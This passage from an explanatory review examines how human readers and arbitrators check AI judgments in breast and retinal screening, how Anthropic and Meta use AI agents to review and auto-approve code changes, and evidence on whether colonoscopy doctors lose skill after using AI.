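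Sossavi, Roy and Molière reach a similar view after pooling 13 studies with about a million scans. They found that using AI to sort scans consistently reduced work, but warn that using it to replace a second reader may only shift the effort to arbitration. Most of the studies were simulations on past scans.

A large trial in England, EDITH, is set to compare the two approaches directly. It has a group with AI as the second reader, a group in which AI decides whether a scan gets one reader or two, and a group with two human readers and no AI. According to ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the plan is to include 660,000 women at about 30 centers and to measure cancers, arbitrations, readers' behavior and costs. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reported its launch in November 2026.

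### Correct recalls that arbitrators overruled

The additional disagreements in the NHS study were informative. Before arbitration, at least one of the first reader and the AI had recalled about 473 of the 723 women with cancer, while at least one of the two human readers had recalled about 403. After arbitration, the totals were 356 with the AI and 347 with two human readers, so the AI's advantage shrank from about 70 cancers to nine.

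The advantage had come entirely from cancers that doctors diagnosed later, either between screenings or at the next one. The first reader or the AI had recalled 124 of these 371 cancers, and the arbitrators upheld 31 of those recalls. With two human readers, one or both had recalled 51, and the arbitrators upheld 21.

The arbitrators overruled 93 correct recalls by the AI, 80 of which were for later cancers. The AI on its own had recalled roughly 105 later cancers, so the arbitrators acted on only about a quarter of those recalls, far below the 95% assumed in the break-even model.

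The arbitrators often had good reasons. Independent experts had recorded the cancer's location for 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of these cases the AI had recalled a woman who had cancer but marked only places where there was none. In 44 cases it had marked the cancer correctly, but in 20 of those it had also marked something harmless. Three quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, which the arbitrators could see and the AI did not use. If a suspicious area had looked the same three years before, an arbitrator might reasonably have dismissed it.

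False alarms were also much more common than cancers. The arbitrators rejected 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms, about 25 for each correct recall they rejected. If the centers had skipped arbitration and recalled every woman picked out by the first reader or the AI, they would have found about 117 more cancers but recalled about 3,900 more women without cancer, or 33 for each additional cancer. Telling arbitrators to trust the AI more would move the program toward that outcome. Arbitrators would need a way to tell the AI's correct warnings from its false alarms, and the AI in this study showed them boxes on the image without indicating how confident it was.

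Arbitrators also miss cancers when no AI is involved. In cases read by two humans, the new arbitrators dismissed 26 of the 352 cancers that the centers had found at the original screening.

Human arbitration can therefore cancel an advantage that looks large in a simulation. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested the same version of Google's AI on 115,973 mammograms. Alone, the AI had a sensitivity of 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first reader. Simulated use of the AI as a second reader increased cancer detection by 17.7%. With real arbitrators, Warren and colleagues found 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 7.6, a difference that could be due to chance. The studies used different sets of scans, so arbitration may not fully explain why their results differ.

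### More skepticism toward an AI than a colleague

Warren and colleagues' arbitrators knew which opinions came from the AI, so some may have discounted its warnings. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether readers treat an AI's opinion differently from a colleague's. Four radiologists reviewed scans of 220 women after a first reader had marked suspicious areas. The researchers decided at random whether the first reader was an AI or one of five other radiologists, and whether to tell the second reader which it was. The AI's marks looked the same as the radiologists' marks.

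When first readings were equally right or wrong, the second reader's odds of deciding correctly were about twice as high if the reading came from the AI rather than a human. Most of this effect came from second readers rejecting the AI's false alarms. Second readers corrected the first reader in 19.1% of cases when they knew the source of the reading, compared with 13.6% when they did not. These percentages cover both human and AI first readers, so they show that disclosure helped, but not that the benefit was specific to AI.

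This is evidence against the general claim that people defer to machines. It agrees with the earlier finding that radiologists gave an AI's evidence too little weight. The second readers in this study had also received a summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes, so they had reason to doubt the AI.

The second readers overruled the AI more readily than they overruled a colleague, both when it was wrong and when it was right. They dismissed 13 cancers that the first reader had correctly marked, and in all 13 cases the first reader was the AI.

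The additional corrections did not make up for the AI's additional errors. The researchers had set the AI to find about as many cancers as the radiologists did, but at that setting it raised more false alarms. Final decisions were correct 80.8% of the time after an AI's first reading and 85.0% after a radiologist's.

The study provides less evidence on how second readers respond when the first reader marks nothing. In 52 readings, the first reader (AI or human) had missed a cancer, and the second reader found it in 20 of them (38%). The study had no group of second readers who saw no first opinion, so it can't show whether the absence of a mark made second readers search less.

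The sample was also small and unusual. Of the 220 women, 85 had cancer, compared with about six in 1,000 in ordinary screening, so readers had far more reason to stay alert. The readers also had no earlier mammograms for comparison. One of the researchers, Mickaël Tardy, works for Hera-MI, which makes the AI. The result shows that specialists do not always defer to AI, but it is weak evidence of how often they would correct it in routine work.

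### Shared errors never reach an arbitrator

Arbitrators can correct an error only if somebody disputes it. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (Baek, Oh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happened with 6,904 photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Three specialists had each judged every photograph without seeing the AI's opinion or one another's. The researchers combined the AI's decision with one specialist's and used a second specialist's judgment to settle any disagreement.

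This reduced the number of human readings by 46% to 49%. For diabetic retinopathy, which is eye damage from diabetes, sensitivity was between 95.9% and 96.8%, depending on which specialists took part. With specialists alone it was 97.4%, and the differences were not statistically significant. For age-related macular degeneration, which damages central vision, two of the three combinations were more sensitive than the specialists alone, at 91.6% and 95.0% compared with 84.5%, but they also raised more false alarms.

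The process was much better at correcting the AI's false alarms than its misses.

| Disease | AI's false alarms corrected | AI's misses corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Macular degeneration | 64% to 94% | 3% to 30% |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 90% to 97% | 46% to 54% |

Under these rules, both specialists have to contradict the AI to correct it. This is easy when the AI reports disease in a healthy eye, because specialists rarely make the same mistake, but harder when it misses a faint sign of disease, because they may miss it too. For macular degeneration, the three specialists reported disease in 7.8%, 12.5% and 17.4% of photographs, compared with 14.2% in the study's final diagnoses. The strictest specialist reported just over half as many cases as the final diagnoses did, and so could not have contradicted the AI on many of the cases it missed.

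The study simulated arbitration using judgments that the specialists had made independently. Real arbitrators would probably see the earlier opinions, and the NHS results suggest that this could change their decisions in either direction. Two of the four researchers work for VUNO, which makes the AI, but the comparison probably favored the human readers because the specialists' own judgments helped determine the correct diagnoses.

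Baek and colleagues conclude that arbitration can correct an AI's errors only when the human readers do not make the same errors. If the AI and the first specialist both clear a diseased eye, their agreement ends the review before the second specialist, who might have seen the disease, looks at the photograph.

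## Records from workplaces: code review and colonoscopy

Software companies get less consistent feedback on missed errors than breast screening programs do, because a faulty change to a program may crash it within minutes or do no visible harm for years. They have still handed much of their code review to AI, and Anthropic and Meta have both published results. The best evidence on whether people lose their own skill when they use AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera.

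### How the Claude Code team reviews changes

Anthropic merged about 2,500 changes a day into its main body of code in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September, according to Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*. At ten minutes each, reading a day's changes in September would keep 625 people busy for eight hours. The team that builds Claude Code, the company's AI programming tool, keeps its code separately but has a similar problem, because Claude writes about 90% of it. A change to Claude Code now goes through these steps:

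1. Claude runs the tests on its own work, and a second agent reviews the change in a fresh session.
2. Once somebody proposes the change for merging, a standard set of automated tests runs. A failure blocks the change.
3. Several Claude agents search for bugs in parallel. Other agents vote on each suspected bug, and the ones that survive go to the author in order of severity. A separate review covers security. Unresolved findings from either review block the change.
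4. A classifier estimates the risk and asks for approval from nobody, one person or two people.
5. The tests run again on the latest version of the code. Anthropic's employees use the new version before customers do, and the team can quickly switch off a faulty feature or undo the change.

In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a developer who blogs as paddo (2026) lists parts of the code that always need a person's approval: billing, the automatic updater and the files that control the tests.

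The vote in the third step can only remove findings. It protects the author from false alarms, but a bug that none of the searching agents noticed never comes to a vote, just as a cancer that both readers miss never reaches an arbitrator. The agents that search and vote are all versions of Claude, and Claude also wrote most of the code, so they are likely to share some blind spots with each other and with the code's author.

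The team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, and with no increase in reverts (changes undone after merging) or incidents (failures in the running product). Wang counts the time people spend repairing faults as well as reviewing, since a team gains nothing by cutting review if it then spends the saved hours on repairs.

An author who is the only human reviewer knows what the change was meant to do, which an AI reviewer often cannot work out from the code. But she has also followed Claude's work from the start and wants the change to merge, so her approval is not independent in procedure or incentives. A second person would add some independence even if they were no better at finding bugs.

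When Anthropic launched its review product in March 2026, the AI only commented on code changes, and approval was "still a human call", according to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. The share of the company's changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% with the product. By October, a change to Claude Code that a classifier rated safe could merge without human approval. Anthropic gives its customers more cautious advice. Its *AI in the PR review loop* tells them to block every change until the person responsible for that part of the code has approved it.

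### What a falling revert rate shows

From June to September 2026, the number of changes merged into Claude Code more than doubled, and the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. The team may still have had just as many faulty changes to deal with. For example, if merged changes had exactly doubled and the share reverted had fallen by 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more changes in September than in June.

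Reverts are a good measure of errors that somebody notices soon, such as a feature that crashes. A security hole that nobody has exploited causes no revert or incident, and neither does code that works today but will be hard to modify next year. Teams can also respond to a fault without a revert, by writing a fix or switching the feature off. As AI makes fixes easier, teams have less reason to revert, so the share of changes reverted could fall even if the code contained as many errors as before.

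A different mix of changes could have the same effect. Suppose a team merges 1,000 difficult changes a month and reverts 4% of them. AI then lets the team add 1,200 routine changes a month, and the team reverts 0.5% of those. The share of all changes reverted falls from 4% to 2.1%, although nobody has become better at writing or reviewing code. Claude may also have written better code in September than in June, which would lower the share without an improvement in review.

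Even with these explanations, the result is still some evidence about AI review. If AI review had been letting through many obvious faults, the revert rate would probably have risen on a team that merges this much code. But the two figures don't show which faults the human approvers caught and which the AI reviewers caught.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells AI review. In November 2026 it launched Claude Ship, whose agents can fix and approve changes (Kobie, 2026, *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*). The company warns customers that the service may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities.

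The team has a more direct test of its AI reviewer. According to paddo, the team turns every past incident into a test case and adopts a new prompt, tool or model for the reviewer only if it improves the score on these cases. This is better than judging the reviewer by its comments. But the cases are all errors that eventually caused trouble, so the score cannot measure how well the reviewer finds errors that stay hidden.

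AI review can also go on too long. One change went through more than 50 rounds overnight, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes a reviewer that focused mostly on existing code. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and prompts the author to rethink the change.

### A second model after Claude

Paddo has a model from another company review each change after Claude has reviewed it. Over about five weeks, other models did 51 of these follow-up reviews. In 45 of them, the other model found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and in 29 it found a serious one. One bug counted a customer's refund twice, and another let users read each other's files. About a quarter of the other models' findings were wrong.

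These counts are rough, as paddo acknowledges. One large change accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews with serious bugs, and some of the bugs may have entered the code after Claude's review. The logs also don't show what a second review by Claude would have found, or whether the other models were simply better reviewers, as GPT-5.4 may have been in Song's experiment. They are good evidence that one pass by Claude leaves serious bugs behind, but weaker evidence that another company's model is the best way to find them.

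### Meta's automatic approvals

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average change merged by a person at Meta contained 105.9% more lines of code than a year earlier, and that each developer produced 51% more changes a month. If both figures describe the same changes, each developer now merges about three times as much code. AI agents account for more than 80% of the growth in the number of changes. Reviewers have not kept up. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling, and some large groups have had thousands waiting for review.

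Meta's response is a system called RADAR, which approves low-risk changes without a human reviewer. It first excludes sensitive code, such as code that affects financial reporting. A statistical model then ranks changes by how likely they are to cause an incident. Only the safest 5% of changes written by people normally qualify, compared with the safest 50% of changes from AI sources with a good record. A language model then reads each qualifying change and approves it only if every part belongs to a category that Meta considers safe, such as deleting unused code, and the model's confidence is at least 8 out of 10. Approved changes from AI agents merge automatically after a delay in which a person can object.

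By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. Meta reverted RADAR's changes a third as often as other changes, and RADAR's changes caused incidents a fiftieth as often. Adams and colleagues also report that the median time to finish a change fell by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, interprets the figure as 3.3 times faster, or a cut of about 70%.

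The low incident rate is weak evidence about the quality of the AI's review, because RADAR selects changes that were unlikely to cause trouble in the first place. To illustrate the risk model, Adams and colleagues describe a setting at which it flags 10% of changes, including 60% of those that cause incidents. At that setting, a flagged change would be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, regardless of who reviewed it. RADAR usually selects more strictly, so selection could explain much of the difference in incident rates. Adams and colleagues say that the comparison is not causal. They add that engineers may fix a fault without recording an incident, and that it can be hard to tell which of several recent changes caused one.

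A footnote in the paper comes closer to measuring what human review contributes. Experts at Meta examined all the incidents and deemed none "to have been detected by a human reviewer". RADAR is meant to merge changes without human review, so this presumably means that a reviewer would not have caught the faults. If so, human review would have prevented none of the incidents, though it might still have caught errors that were too small to count as incidents or had not yet caused one.

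Meta could test this by sending a random sample of the changes that RADAR approves to reviewers who don't know about the approval. RADAR reviews up to 25,000 changes a day and approves about 60% of them, so a 1% sample would mean about 150 human reviews a day. Planted errors would also help, because real errors are rare in such safe changes.

### What other companies measure

AI review has spread well beyond these two companies. GitHub, where many companies and volunteers store their code, reports that its Copilot tool has done more than 60 million reviews and that an agent takes part in more than one in five reviews on the site (Osmani, *Agentic Code Review*).

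A survey by LeadDev, a publisher for software managers, gives some idea of how companies use it. The sponsor was CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review and benefits if companies worry about their review capacity. The survey reached 377 engineers and managers in the US and Europe, of whom 325 answered every question. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders*, reports these answers, among others:

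| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| AI agents review code that those agents wrote | 47% |
| Developers still review most or all AI-written code by hand | 82% |
| Very confident of understanding AI-written code as well as human-written code | 26% |
| Understand what the code is for, but not every detail | 58% |
| A person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags | 74% |
| The organization tracks errors that reach the finished product | 22% |

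The first two answers are compatible, because a person can read a change after an agent has reviewed it. The survey suggests that this is common but that the reading is often shallow. A reviewer who understands the purpose of a change but not its details can notice that it does the wrong thing, but may miss a small mistake in the implementation.

Most of these organizations have people check the AI's flags, but few count the errors that reach the product because both the AI and the reviewers missed them. More of them (30%) track how much AI they use.

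### Polish doctors after the arrival of AI

In a colonoscopy, doctors look for and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points in a pooled analysis of 20 randomized trials, cited in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025).

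Four Polish clinics introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021, as part of a trial in which it was on for some days and off for others. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 procedures done without AI in the three months before it arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

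The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. At the old rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but the true effect could be small.

Other factors could explain the fall in detection. The first period was mostly in autumn and the second mostly in winter. The patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the fall. The reasons for the procedures also changed, and the researchers did not know the reason in more than a third of cases. Most importantly, every clinic in the study introduced AI, so nobody knows whether detection would have fallen without it. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis,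 Sánchez (2026) treats such evidence as a signal that needs testing.

The harm to patients is also uncertain. The doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, in both periods, at 0.062 and 0.063 per procedure. They found six cancers before the AI was introduced and eight after. The missing adenomas may therefore have been mostly less dangerous.

### The Norwegian trial

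*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The outcome was the share of procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth of any type) of 5 millimeters or more.

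| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven doctors with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six doctors with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while the AI was on. Neither group did significantly worse after losing it than before getting it. Six of the 13 doctors had a lower detection rate at the end than at the start, five had a higher one, and two had about the same rate.

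The trial therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the Polish result, because the two studies measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided detection fell, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 millimeters, so if the Polish doctors mainly missed small adenomas, a similar loss in Norway would hardly have shown up.

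The trial could also have missed a real decline. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. The AI did not improve their detection while it was on, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their final phase came about 17 months after their first, on average, so ordinary progress could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer procedures in the final phase.

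Other evidence has the same difficulty. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, presents the study's results as reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues report that doctors' detection without AI held steady in that study, but note that the study lasted three years, long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons.

### Practice as a running cost

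*Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* (2026) defines deskilling as the loss of competence through less independent practice. On this view, unaided work builds skill, and skill fades over time. A company that automates part of a job saves labor on every case from the first day, but its workers' skills take longer to decline, so early figures for the labor saved leave out the unaided work needed to maintain those skills.

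The earlier break-even example can include this cost. Suppose the assisted reviewer must handle some cases without AI to keep finding 60% of unflagged errors, and otherwise finds only 10%. Each practice case has a net value of $20, compared with $38.25 for an assisted case. If one case in ten is for practice, the average value is about $36.40 per case, compared with $30.75 without practice.

But the organization could also block every flagged decision and employ no reviewer, which is worth $35 a case. Practice is better than that only if it takes up less than about 18% of cases. The limit rises to about 54% if the reviewer sees the AI's flags after finishing each practice case, because the organization then keeps all of the AI's catches and loses only the extra $6 that an unaided check costs. *The Institutional Window* calculates shares of unaided work ranging from 48% to 98% in its examples,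 so most would cost too much even under this arrangement.

In colonoscopy, the AI works during the examination, so a doctor who wanted its help after an unaided search would have to inspect the bowel twice. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (2026) reports that the AI adds nine seconds to each inspection. Patients therefore bear the risk when doctors practice without AI. If AI raises detection by 8.1 percentage points, 100 practice procedures without it would leave about eight patients with adenomas that the doctor would have found with AI.

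Doctors have nevertheless called for such practice. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduled periods with the AI off, either in routine work or in simulations, and separate audits of doctors' performance with and without it. They don't estimate the cost. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports no agreement even on whether AI-assisted colonoscopy is cost-effective. Practice in simulations would avoid examining patients without AI, but somebody would have to show that it preserves the skill.

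The Polish study gives a reason to doubt that switching the AI off periodically is enough. After the clinics introduced AI, they still performed 648 of 1,382 procedures (47%) without it, and detection in those procedures fell anyway. If the AI caused the fall, lack of practice is an unlikely explanation, since doctors with decades of experience would hardly forget how to find adenomas within three months while doing half their work unaided. They may instead have changed how they search. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on, and a doctor who gets used to waiting for a mark may search less when no mark can appear. Training in how to search might correct such a habit better than more hours of practice would.

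A loss of unaided skill also affects the AI's net benefit. Suppose AI use lowers detection by 6 points when the AI is off, as in Poland, and raises it 8.1 points above the original level when it is on. A clinic would then detect more overall if it used the AI in more than 43% of procedures. But the doctors working without AI in the randomized trials may already have been relying on it. In a reply to van de Sande and colleagues, the Polish researchers warn that this could exaggerate the AI's benefit. If those doctors had lost the same 6 points, the true gain over the original level would be only 2.1 points, and the clinic would have to use the AI in more than 74% of procedures to detect more overall. The researchers describe their study as hypothesis-generating, so these percentages only show how much the AI's benefit depends on whether its result is correct.

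Van de Sande and colleagues also argue that losing a skill is not always harmful. A doctor who gives less attention to spotting polyps may give more to inspecting hidden folds of the bowel or deciding what to remove. If the AI were always available and missed nothing important, maintaining the old skill would be wasteful. But a reviewer needs that skill to find what the AI misses while it is on, and neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study measured how well doctors did this.

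Software teams also have to maintain their knowledge of their own code. Wang describes review as having two purposes, finding faults and building this knowledge. Houck adds that review teaches junior engineers how experienced ones think. They learn this while checking real changes, so the training has no separate budget whose loss a manager would notice. According to InfoQ, the Claude Code team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of the code any more.

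At Meta, Adams and colleagues judge that the time RADAR saves is currently worth the loss of shared knowledge, because the changes it approves differ from those that people usually review. They expect this could change as RADAR takes on more. Only the riskiest changes still go to a person, and an engineer who has stopped reading the routine changes around them will know less about the code she reviews.
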